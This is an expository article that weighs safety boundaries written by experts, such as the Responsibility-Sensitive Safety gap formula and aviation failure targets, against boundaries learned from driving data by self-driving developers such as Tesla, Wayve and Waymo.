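# Expert-specified boundaries versus large training data in safety-critical machine learning

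## Two ways to draw a safety boundary

A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill, injure or cause other grave harm. Aircraft controls, nuclear reactors and hospital ventilators are long-standing examples. Many newer ones, most notably self-driving cars, depend on machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to examples instead of writing out its rules. These systems have boundaries they must not cross, such as a minimum gap to the car ahead or a blood glucose level below which an insulin pump must not let a patient fall. Experts can specify a boundary using physics, law or professional knowledge, or a model can learn it from data. Engineers disagree about whether enough data can replace expert-specified boundaries, and the amount of data is only part of the dispute.

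Such a line is generally called a decision boundary. It separates the inputs or states a system treats one way from those it treats another way. On a chart with a car's speed along the bottom and its distance to the car ahead up the side, each moment of driving is a point. A cruise control might brake whenever its point falls below a curve that rises from left to right, because a faster car needs more room. That curve is its decision boundary. If the system also considers the wetness of the road and the speed of the other car, the curve becomes a surface in four dimensions, which can't be drawn but separates the states in the same way. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (2021) contains a similar chart for a real car-following controller. The researchers computed curves above which the gap counts as safe, then plotted recorded field driving on the same chart, and all of it fell on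 the safe side.

### One question, two boundaries

An expert-specified boundary is one that people write down before, or apart from, any training of a model. For example, an expert can use the physics of braking to judge whether the gap to the car ahead is safe. The car behind keeps moving at full speed while its driver reacts, then needs more distance to brake, especially in the wet and even more so on ice. Engineers have turned this reasoning into an exact formula, and road authorities have turned it into rules of thumb. Under Rule 126 of the British Highway Code, drivers should never get closer than their overall stopping distance. On high-speed roads they should leave a gap of at least two seconds, at least double that in the wet, and up to ten times as much on ice.

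Even the two-second rule has two possible safety boundaries, depending on what the car ahead might do. In *Campaign urges drivers to use the two-second rule*, the road-safety body UKROEd says a driver at 70 mph needs a gap of 3.1 seconds, or 96 metres, whereas two seconds at that speed is only about 63 metres. If the car ahead brakes no harder than the car behind can, the following driver mainly needs room to react, and two seconds is usually enough, but if it hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the following driver needs the whole stopping distance.

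Lawmakers have set similar boundaries for machines. UN Regulation 157 (republished by Lexploria) requires a car with automated lane keeping to hold a minimum time gap that depends on its speed. If another car cuts in, the system must restore the gap at the next opportunity, without braking harshly unless there is an emergency.

The other way to answer is to look at what drivers do. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (Huang, Zhang and Peng, 2018) analyzes 161,009 stretches in which one car followed another, recorded by 98 cars with forward-facing cameras in a large Michigan road trial. On highways, the drivers' average gap was 1.42 seconds, and the middle half of drivers averaged between 1.21 and 1.60 seconds. The researchers also found the gap that each driver went below only 2.5 percent of the time, which was about 0.44 seconds on highways.

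Someone still has to turn these numbers into a limit for the machine, which could be the average gap, the closest gap that drivers tolerate, or something in between. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a controller with an efficiency reward that is highest at about 1.3 seconds, the gap that drivers chose most often in 1,341 recorded events. For comparison, the paper notes that Germany recommends a gap of 1.8 seconds and fines drivers for gaps below 0.9. *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) fits the boundary to a single driver. Its cruise control infers the driver's preferred gap from their past trips and adjusts it whenever they take over. In simulator trials with human drivers, this cut interventions by up to 62.8 percent, which is good evidence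 that the drivers liked the gap but rather weak evidence that it was long enough. Both papers use learned boundaries, which result from fitting a model to examples.

At 70 mph the various lines fall as follows.

| Line | Seconds | Metres at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| British stopping distance | 3.1 | 96 |
| British minimum on fast roads | 2.0 | 63 |
| German recommendation | 1.8 | 56 |
| Average of Michigan drivers on highways | 1.42 | 44 |
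| Gap with the most efficiency credit for the trained controller | 1.3 | 41 |
| German threshold for fines | 0.9 | 28 |
| Closest following by Michigan drivers | 0.44 | 14 |

The average Michigan driver keeps less than half the British stopping distance, and on nearly all days nothing bad happens. A boundary drawn from recorded driving describes those days, while the experts' boundary is meant to prevent a crash when the car ahead stops suddenly.

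### How safe is safe enough

Machine learning researchers usually grade a model by its accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired a study of machine learning in safety-critical systems for the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. He said that researchers may be content when a model is right 95 or 97 percent of the time, but that engineers would like an error rate of one in a billion where a failure can kill (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). The study, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), gives the example of a model described in 2019 that correctly classified 97.0 percent of the pictures in a standard image recognition test. Its error rate, three in a hundred, is thirty million times higher than one in a billion. The committee judged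 that existing machine learning methods could not close that gap alone.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from aviation. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, a failure condition that would normally destroy the aircraft should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) traces the figure to the 1970s, when aircraft had roughly four accidents per million hours and perhaps a tenth of those had to do with aircraft systems. Regulators wanted to improve on that and set a target of less than one such accident per ten million hours. They then made a round guess that a typical large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could kill, and divided the target by a hundred. The resulting limit applies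 to each failure condition separately, not to the whole aircraft.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, reaches the same number for cars in a different way. They estimated that human driving causes about one death per million hours and assumed that the public would accept self-driving cars only if they were a thousand times safer, or about one death per billion hours.

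The ratio between the two kinds of figure can mislead, because accuracy is measured per picture and the aviation target per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 in an hour, and a model with 97 percent accuracy would misread about a thousand of them. Most of those errors would do no harm, since the next picture corrects them or the misread object is a bush beside the road. The danger is a rare run of errors that lasts long enough to cause a crash, and benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how often that happens. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who sat on the same committee, drew a contrast between the two fields that doesn't depend on this ratio. Frueh reports him as saying that machine learning has mostly focused on the average case and safety engineering on the worst.

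Not every part of a system has to reach one in a billion, either. The FAA guidance also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, so designers plan for parts to fail and provide backups. The National Academies committee suggested the same approach for learned parts, with radar and lidar (laser ranging) as backups for when a camera model misses something.

### How a model learns, and where its mistakes go

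Three training methods come up often in this dispute. In supervised learning, people label each example with the right answer, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match. A model trained on thousands of traffic scenes labelled "safe gap" or "too close" would learn a boundary between the two.

Imitation learning trains a controller to copy an expert's recorded actions. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning in which the input is what the driver saw and the correct output is what the driver did with the pedals. Nobody labels any gap as safe, and the boundary is implicit in when drivers braked.

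In reinforcement learning, the controller learns by trial and error instead of from an expert's actions. It tries different actions, usually in simulation, where a crash does no harm, and gradually learns to maximise a numerical reward. But people have to write that reward or fit it to data, so they can set much of the safety boundary through it. The 1.3-second controller, for example, learned this way from a reward that encoded other people's habits.

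In all of these methods, the examples or the reward take the place of the written requirement used in ordinary engineering. The National Academies committee similarly describes a learned component as having training examples instead of the written specification that a conventional component has.

It also matters a great deal whether a model works in a closed loop, where its outputs change the inputs it receives next. If a model that reads chest X-rays misses a tumour, the patient may suffer badly, but the next X-ray is unaffected. A controller that balances a pole upright on a moving cart works in a closed loop, because each push changes the pole's angle, which is the controller's next input. The pole is also an unstable system, meaning that a small deviation grows unless something actively corrects it. A push that comes slightly late leaves the pole leaning further, so the next push must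 be stronger.

Engineers can test the X-ray model fairly on old images. Testing a controller this way is called open-loop evaluation, which scores a model's outputs against recorded data without letting those outputs change what follows. This can overstate the pole balancer's ability, because every recorded state comes from a pole that somebody else kept upright. Driving involves both kinds of task. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that engineers can check a car's sensing offline against large sets of recordings with known answers, but not its planning, because other drivers react to what the car does. Following a car is an easier control task than balancing a pole, but errors still carry forward, because a car that brakes late makes its next decision from a shorter gap.

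### Four sources of error

A learned boundary can be misplaced because the training data contains too few examples. Cars ahead rarely stop abruptly, and a model trained on only three such stops can make only a rough estimate of how much room they require. Recording more driving on the same roads will capture more of these stops, and the estimate will stabilize. The only difficulty is the amount of driving needed, which becomes impractically large when the events are very rare.

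Examples can also be biased or confounded, however many there are. Huang and colleagues kept only stretches of car-following that lasted more than 50 seconds, with no lane change and no third car cutting in. This suited their purpose, and they studied cut-ins separately. But a boundary fitted to the 161,009 stretches alone would be based on data that lack the moments when a gap suddenly becomes too small, and ten times as many stretches chosen in the same way would not add them. Dietterich complains in Frueh that training data are often a by-product of ordinary business, with little connection to where the system will work. Confounding is harder to spot. Suppose that drivers close up only when the road is dry and they are alert. The records will then contain short gaps with few crashes, and a model fitted without data on either condition may treat short gaps as harmless.

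A third difficulty is that the system can bring about situations its training data barely covers. A controller that copies careful drivers is trained mostly on the situations careful drivers get into. Once its own small mistakes have carried it to 14 metres at 70 mph, it has few examples of how to recover and may make a larger mistake. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. Recording more careful drivers does little to help, because the controller itself causes the shift. Records of what people do after the controller has gone wrong can help. Zhao and colleagues used something similar when they retrained their cruise control on the stretches in which drivers had taken over.

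Some questions also depend on value judgments, which records can't settle. Longer gaps between cars prevent more crashes but reduce how much traffic a road can carry, and someone has to judge how much of one to give up for the other. The National Academies committee treats tolerable risk as something that engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to settle together, and notes that the answer for a passenger aircraft differs from the answer for the same aircraft in military use. Records show how people behave, not how much risk is tolerable. According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025), 44 percent of cars on free-flowing motorways exceeded the speed limit in 2024. A model that faithfully copied those drivers would speed too, and a larger sample would only make it match their speeds more accurately. One could survey people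 about the risks they accept, but somebody would still have to decide whose answers count.

More data of the same kind reliably fixes only a shortage of examples. A larger dataset may also help with other problems if it is more varied, but that improvement comes from the variety.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to build. Some think that with enough varied data and computing power, a learned boundary will eventually outperform any that experts can write, even in rare and dangerous cases. Others think that where a mistake can kill, people should write the boundary from physics, law and professional knowledge, so that anyone can inspect it and engineers can prove that the machine respects it. Still others, Pappas among them, would let a learned controller operate within fixed limits, with a safety filter that checks each proposed action and changes it only if it would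 break a limit.

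## The case for letting data draw the boundary

Advocates of learned boundaries start from the gap between what experts do and what they can state. A driving instructor can recite the two-second rule, but she may be unable to explain, beyond citing experience, how she knew that the van ahead was about to pull over without signalling. A boundary that engineers write from her answers will omit such judgments, but recordings of her driving will contain at least some of them.

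### What experts can't write down

In the 1980s, AI developers built expert systems, programs made of if-then rules that engineers drew from specialists. According to *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, published in Communications of the ACM, some were competent, notably in medical diagnosis and machine repair, but none performed as well as a human expert. Many researchers thought the programs needed more rules and facts, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought no number of rules would be enough.

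He and his brother Stuart based their explanation on how people acquire skills. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1986) treats expertise as the last of five stages. A beginner follows rules but gradually relies on particular cases, until she responds to a whole situation because it resembles others she has handled. An engineer who asks her for rules may then get the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses. Even if she can state a rule, she can't explain how she recognizes that it applies. *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus* (Dreyfus, 1998) adds that expertise may amount to a massive number of special cases, so writing it down would never end.

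The commercial history of expert systems is weaker evidence for Dreyfus's view than it appears. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up a group of early systems and found that most fell into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. The main causes of disuse seemed to be managerial: users didn't accept the systems, developers left, priorities shifted, and companies struggled to move from development to maintenance. The abandoned systems had not generally missed their technical or economic targets, so their disuse is weak evidence about the quality of their rules.

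Dreyfus's argument also works better against rules for good driving than against limits. An expert can say that 14 metres is too close at 70 mph without fully describing good driving. She may struggle to describe how a car should behave when it is nowhere near such a limit, or when two limits conflict.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, says in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that his engineers had this trouble with braking. A car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard. Braking too early makes the car slow, braking too late makes the passengers uncomfortable, and the right balance varies with speed and situation. Tesla used to write such preferences into code, which he says never worked very well.

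### Rules that multiply and collide

Elluswamy gives the example of a road with one lane in each direction and a large puddle across the car's own lane. One sensible rule keeps the car out of the oncoming lane, and another keeps it out of deep water. An engineer can add an exception that lets the car cross over when the road ahead is clear, but must then specify how far ahead, at what speed, and what to do if a cyclist is coming the other way.

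Each new rule can conflict with any existing rule. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. Most of those pairs never conflict, but somebody has to find the ones that do, and some conflicts appear only when three or more rules apply at once. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) argue that the range of driving situations is effectively unbounded, so engineers can spend years adding rules for rare cases that human drivers handle by intuition.

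Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, compares fixing behaviours one at a time to whack-a-mole, because fixing one breaks another. He proposes instead putting all the cases into the training data at the start and making the model large enough to fit them together. Training then adjusts one set of parameters to reduce error across all the cases, so a change that helps with puddles but spoils merging raises the total error.

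But this protection depends on the data. If a change makes the system worse at a case that appears once in ten million examples, the total error barely rises. Tesla therefore also keeps a database of past failures and replays them in simulation against new versions of the software. In one failure, an earlier version had passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night. In the replay, the newer version left more room.

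Elluswamy also showed a Tesla waiting for the last of several chickens to cross a road, and another backing away from idle geese and going around them. He said it is basically impossible for a developer to write code for what a bird wants to do. That is probably right, but the birds posed little danger to anyone in the car. The examples are good evidence that hand-written rules are a poor way to drive a car, but weaker evidence that they are a poor way to set safety limits.

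### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws a broader argument from seventy years of AI research. Sutton found that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helped at first. Progress then leveled off, and a more general method that used far more computation eventually overtook the program.

His first example is the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with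 many layers, later did even better with less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, deep learning replaced methods that searched for edges and simple shapes.

Sutton explains the pattern by the falling price of computation. Massively more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Methods that can use it, such as search and learning, keep improving, while methods that depend on their designers' insights improve only when the designers have new ones. In a social media post reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Elluswamy cited Sutton's essay and said Tesla's approach was on the correct side of the bitter lesson.

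The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed within days, arguing in *A Better Lesson* that human knowledge had only moved elsewhere. People design the network, choose how to train it and label its examples. For instance, engineers built image-recognition networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture, because learning this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

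Brooks also described a network for autonomous driving that classified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and (American) speed limit signs are white. Even with tens of millions of training images, the network had not learned to recognize an object's true colour under changing light. Engineers could create a dataset that taught it to, but Brooks would count that as another way of building in human knowledge. He wanted researchers to compare the total resources used, including human effort and electricity, and noted that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts while a brain uses 20.

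Elluswamy says that Tesla has shipped its self-driving software to 1.3 million cars, which run it on their own computers, so Brooks's worry that such costs would make machine learning impractical has not held up. His point about human knowledge is stronger. In slides from a talk, Rogers (2026) quotes Sutton himself as saying that language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". The same is true of a network that learns from recordings of human drivers. Data advocates can accept this, because their case requires only that people contribute more by supplying examples than by writing rules.

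The lesson is harder to extend to safety. A chess program can play itself millions of times in a perfect simulation, and losing harms no one, whereas traffic simulations are imperfect and a real crash can kill. The goal in Sutton's cases was to win games or make fewer errors overall, and none required a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion. They are good evidence that learned systems will become better drivers on average, but they don't establish whether the worst errors will become rare enough.

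### What modules throw away

Older self-driving systems divide the work among modules. A perception module finds the objects around the car, a prediction module estimates where they will go, and a planning module chooses a path. The perception module typically passes on a list of objects with their positions and speeds, and the planning module never receives the video. Suppose the camera picks up a shape at the roadside that is probably a rubbish bag but could be a crouching child. If the perception module reports a bag, the planning module receives nothing that would make it slow the car.

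Engineers can attach a probability to each object, but they would also have to pass on the uncertainty about its position, its speed and what it will do next. Elluswamy accepts that this is technically possible but doesn't think it works very well in practice.

An end-to-end model, a single network that maps sensor data to a planned path or control commands, doesn't need the list. During training, an algorithm measures the error in the final output and traces it back through the whole network, adjusting each part according to how much it contributed. The early layers can therefore learn to keep whatever details matter for driving, including uncertainty about the bag. In principle, the best achievable performance is at least as good as that of a planner that receives only the list, because a system with the raw video can always produce the list itself and plan from that.

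Elluswamy illustrated the advantage with a highway video in which the car ahead spun out of control. At first it was moving out of the Tesla's path, so a planner that only extended the car's current motion would have predicted no collision. The Tesla braked fairly firmly, at roughly 4 metres per second squared, before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back. The video shows that the system can anticipate an indirect danger, but not how often it does so or how often it brakes unnecessarily.

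The best achievable performance may also be very hard to reach. Elluswamy estimates that seven cameras and 30 seconds of history produce about two billion tokens (the small units of data that a network processes), which the network must reduce to two outputs, the next steering and acceleration. With so much input, it can easily learn false connections. His example is a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* similarly suggests that a network trained to avoid puddles might swerve around a sheet of black plastic.

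Modules rule out many of these false connections in advance, since a planner that receives no information about the branches can't react to them. Tesla tries to rule them out with data instead. Software in its customers' cars detects unusual situations, for example by comparing a model's predictions with what happened, and engineers train on the selected recordings. Joint training therefore keeps more information but needs more data, chosen more carefully, to use it well.

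### How far each company goes

Tesla goes furthest, with a network that takes in video and other sensor data and directly produces the car's next actions. The network can also output the objects it detects or an explanation of a decision in words, which helps engineers find faults, but only the actions drive the car. But Elluswamy warned that a model trained on a large amount of human driving can look amazing in open-loop evaluation and still drive poorly, and that a random sample of recordings is mostly boring highway driving.

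Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, has favoured a single learned system since 2017. In Sequoia Capital's November 2025 interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said that learned systems were outcompeting anything people could code by hand. He was sceptical of combining them with a rule-based system, saying that the combination often gives "the worst of both worlds". But he also said that Wayve can't "just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away", and that it has to design a system that learns from data throughout and still lets engineers make a convincing case that it is safe.

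Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, accepts much of the argument but not its conclusion. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the industry's early collection of specialized models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, as "modular spaghetti" that became unmaintainable. Waymo now prefers fewer, larger models that learn what is relevant from data "rather than brittle human priors" (assumptions people build in before training).

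Waymo rejects pure end-to-end driving because it is hard to understand how such a system makes decisions. The company keeps detailed maps, lidar and radar, and a separate layer checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends favour its own long head start. Tesla has a commercial interest too, since it has already sold many cars without lidar.

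Even fully learned driving systems depend on people's choices about safety. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-step method in which a model first imitates good drivers and then improves through reinforcement learning that rewards larger safety margins, among other things. People set that reward, and the model works out how to earn it in each situation, a task that advocates of learned driving think people do badly.

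### What the position predicts

If the advocates are right, serious failures should fall steadily in both rare and common situations as developers add varied data and computing power, without engineers writing a new rule for each situation. It would count against this view if the failure rate levelled off well above what people would tolerate, or if everyday mistakes disappeared while the rare fatal ones remained.

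The companies' own results so far fit the prediction but barely test its claim about rare failures. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that Wayve's model passed significantly more tests of unfamiliar situations as its training data grew from 10 to 500 hours. Elluswamy says Tesla's software drove in China before the company had trained it on any Chinese data. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a single model that drove in 90 cities in 90 days without retraining, and Wayve had no earlier data from 14 percent of those cities.

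That is impressive evidence that general driving skill carries over to new places. But the tour had logged only a little over 10,000 hours, all with human supervision. Human driving results in about one death per million hours, so a system ten times as deadly would still have about a 90 percent chance of completing 10,000 hours without killing anyone.

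## The case for boundaries written by experts

A written limit applies even in situations nobody has recorded. If the car ahead brakes harder than any car in the training data, a learned boundary has to extrapolate from gentler stops, and developers can't easily tell how accurate it will be. With a formula based on stopping distances, developers can enter the higher braking rate and calculate the gap needed. Supporters of expert-specified boundaries also want limits that engineers can prove sufficient and outsiders can inspect, so that a court can work out who broke them after a crash. They also see no reason to train a network to learn mechanics from examples when the equations are already known.

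The best-developed example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017. They did so partly because they thought no company could drive enough test miles to prove a car safe. Mobileye builds RSS into its products, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the central formula is short enough for anyone to check.

### Deriving the safe gap

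Two cars are driving in the same lane when the one in front brakes as hard as it can. The gap the car behind needs depends on six quantities:

- v is the speed of the car behind, and u the speed of the car ahead.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the response time, before the car behind starts to brake.
- a is the hardest the car behind might accelerate during that time.
- b is the braking rate that the car behind will at least reach afterwards.
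- B is the hardest the car ahead might brake.

RSS assumes the worst at each step. During the response time, the car behind may even be speeding up. It covers vρ from the speed it already had and another aρ²/2 from accelerating, and by the end its speed is v + ρa. Then it brakes. A car that slows steadily from a speed s at a rate b takes s/b seconds to stop and averages half its starting speed, so it covers s²/(2b). Here that comes to (v + ρa)²/(2b). By the same reasoning the car ahead covers u²/(2B) before it stops, which gives the car behind that much more road to use. The minimum gap is therefore:

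d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the formula counts it as zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with ρ at half a second and a, b and B at 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The car behind covers 10.4 metres while it reacts, reaching 21.5 metres per second, and another 57.8 metres while it brakes. The car ahead stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be about 43 metres, or 2.2 seconds, slightly more than the British two-second rule.

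If the car behind brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², its braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the minimum gap falls to about 24 metres, or 1.2 seconds.

### Physics with adjustable numbers

The form of the formula comes from physics, but people choose the values of ρ, a, b and B. The table changes one assumption at a time from the first example.

| Assumption | Gap at 20 m/s | Gap at 70 mph |
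|---|---|---|
| First example (ρ = 0.5, a = 3, b = 4, B = 8) | 43 m | 89 m |
| Car behind brakes harder (b = 6) | 24 m | 44 m |
| Car behind reacts more slowly (ρ = 1) | 63 m | 119 m |
| Car ahead might stop instantly (B infinite) | 68 m | 150 m |

At 70 mph, the distance in the first row is close to the British Highway Code's stopping distance of 96 metres, and the distance in the second matches the Michigan drivers' average gap of 44 metres. Two experts could agree on the whole derivation and still set distances that differ by almost as much as these two figures.

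Some of these choices involve more than safety. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes b as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so a higher b means shorter gaps but rougher stops. B concerns how hard other people's cars might brake. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a car could guarantee never to hit the one in front only by assuming that the front car brakes like a race car, which would hold up traffic and annoy other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers, with different values for robot cars and for wet or icy roads.

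Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated that the minimum gap between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph) ranges from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car can brake. The longest gap is for a car on ice following one with excellent grip. Such a gap would be unacceptable on a warm summer day, but a shorter one would not be enough on the ice.

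Their solution was to divide the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, into many small regions, such as flat dry road or a steep icy hill. Engineers can then prove a safe gap for the worst case within each region. Some uncertainty remains because the car still has to recognize which region it is in. If it mistakes black ice for a wet road, it will use the correct formula with the wrong value of b.

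Still, a formula lets engineers calculate how much each number changes the required gap. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) studies cars that run some of their driving software on remote computers and sometimes have to switch back to their own. A direct switch took 96 milliseconds on average. Adding that delay to ρ in the first example lengthens the gap by about 3.6 metres.

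### What the proof covers

RSS pairs each limit with a proper response, which is what the car must do when it reaches the limit. A car following another must start braking within time ρ, at a rate of at least b, and continue until it has stopped or the gap is safe again.

The proof that this works is by induction. The car starts with a safe gap. When the gap shrinks to the minimum, the formula guarantees that the car still has room to stop, so the response ends without a collision, and the same reasoning applies from there. Hasuo points out that this reduces a question about the future to a condition the car can check now.

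The design also partly answers the complaint that hand-written rules become too numerous and conflict with one another. The car works out its response to each nearby vehicle separately. In a single lane, each response sets a maximum acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest. These limits can't conflict, however many there are. To keep this property, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to leave out some sensible rules, such as requiring a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. With that rule, a car could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time.

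The number of situations is a harder problem. Hasuo notes that each type of situation, such as a crossing or a cut-in, needs its own rule and proof, and that a complete set would take enormous effort. But each proof remains valid, so the set only grows, and even a partial set protects the car in the situations it covers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal models and safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching head-on.

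The original proof, however, assumes that the car ahead can brake harder than the car behind. Under that assumption, once the car behind is the faster of the two, it stays faster until both have stopped, so checking the gap at the start and at the end is enough. Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can fail if the car behind has the better brakes. Suppose both cars are again travelling at 20 metres per second, but the one behind brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the one ahead at 4. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the car behind stops in a shorter distance. But the car behind closes on the car ahead during its half-second delay, and it needs a gap of about 2.4 metres.

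Koopman and colleagues added a term to the rule to cover a car with good brakes following one with poor brakes. Supporters can fairly say that outsiders found and corrected the fault because the rule was written down. A trained network with the same fault would have had no line for them to correct. But the example also shows that an expert can publish a proof and still leave out an ordinary situation.

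### Who is to blame

No rule can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't escape if one of them swerves into it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is therefore designed to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It is based on the duty of care in negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others.

Mobileye's safety model sets boundaries with five rules. A car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or assume right of way that others haven't given. It must also be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Calcalist's *Mobileye's Mathematical Approach is the Key to the Autonomous Vehicle Revolution* reports that the company's checks of these rules included a US database of six million police accident reports.

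Hasuo explains how such rules could settle liability. If everyone follows them, there are no collisions, so whoever broke a rule is responsible for any collision that happens. This would give manufacturers a clear limit on their liability, which they badly want. But a company could escape responsibility too easily if the numbers in its formula favored its own cars, which is a good reason for someone other than the manufacturer to choose those numbers.

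Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, give the example of a residential street lined with parked cars. Driving slowly protects a child who might run out, but driving too slowly blocks the road. They think society should have a say in that choice through regulation, and they don't see how regulators could dictate the exact behaviour of an end-to-end network. A regulator can change b from 6 to 4 in a formula and know how the gap will change, but a trained network has no single number that controls the gap in this way.

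*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024) argues that a good crash record isn't enough. A self-driving car should crash no more often than people do, but human crash statistics include drunk drivers and people who were texting. The paper therefore also requires a company to eliminate unreasonable risks and to state openly where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable.

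### Bias and variance

Mobileye bases its argument against a single end-to-end network on two kinds of error, bias and variance. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) define bias as the error that results when a model can't represent the full richness of reality. A planner that receives only a list of objects has this problem, and more training data won't fix it. Variance is the error that results when a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones, as when a car brakes for shaking branches.

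Dividing a system into modules adds some bias but reduces variance, while an end-to-end network does the reverse and needs huge amounts of data to compensate for the higher variance. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz concede that their list may be incomplete, but they cite Waymo's cars as evidence that a modular system's bias can be small enough for safe driving. They add that end-to-end networks also have bias, because they have to fit on a car's computer.

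Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, explain why modules can need far less data than end-to-end training. For example, cameras often record unusual farm vehicles at the side of the road but rarely directly in front of the car. A module that detects vehicles can learn from all of these sightings, whereas a network trained only on the driver's actions learns mainly from the few that made the driver brake.

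The same reasoning applies to testing. The chance of missing a vehicle in a dangerous position is the chance that a vehicle is in such a position multiplied by the chance of missing it there. If vehicles in dangerous positions are no harder to detect than others, engineers can estimate both factors from ordinary recordings. Backup sensors add more factors to the calculation. In the paper's example, three nearly independent failures have to coincide, each with a probability of about one in a million. The chance of all three is about one in a billion billion, but engineers need only enough examples to measure rates of one in a million.

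The reduction in data depends heavily on the failures being nearly independent. Suppose a camera and a radar each fail in one moment out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together in one moment out of 100 million. But if heavy spray causes many of the camera's failures, and the radar also fails in half of all the moments when the camera does, both fail together in one moment out of 20,000. Engineers need data on joint failures to tell these cases apart, but joint failures are the rare events that the method was supposed to let them avoid counting.

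Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also estimated how long it would take to remove rare failures by retraining. They imagine a system with a thousand distinct faults, each causing a failure once in a billion hours, so that the system fails about once in a million hours. A million cars each drive for an hour a day, and every failure leads to a perfect repair of the fault that caused it. Making failures ten times rarer requires repairing 900 faults, which they say would take around three years. Their figure assumes about one failure a day throughout, but each repair makes failures rarer, so the work would take more than six years.

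This case is hypothetical, as they acknowledge, and nobody knows the actual distribution of rare failures. It also assumes that each repair fixes only one fault. If learning to handle one kind of fallen load also enables a network to handle twenty others, progress will be much faster, as advocates of learned driving expect.

### What a network need not learn

When a problem already has an exact solution, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz see no benefit in learning one. They observe that ChatGPT, when asked to multiply two four-digit numbers, writes a short program instead of relying on what its network has learned about multiplication. Calculating a car's stopping distance is a similar problem. A network could learn to approximate the distance from recordings, but few recordings show a car braking at its limit, when the answer matters most.

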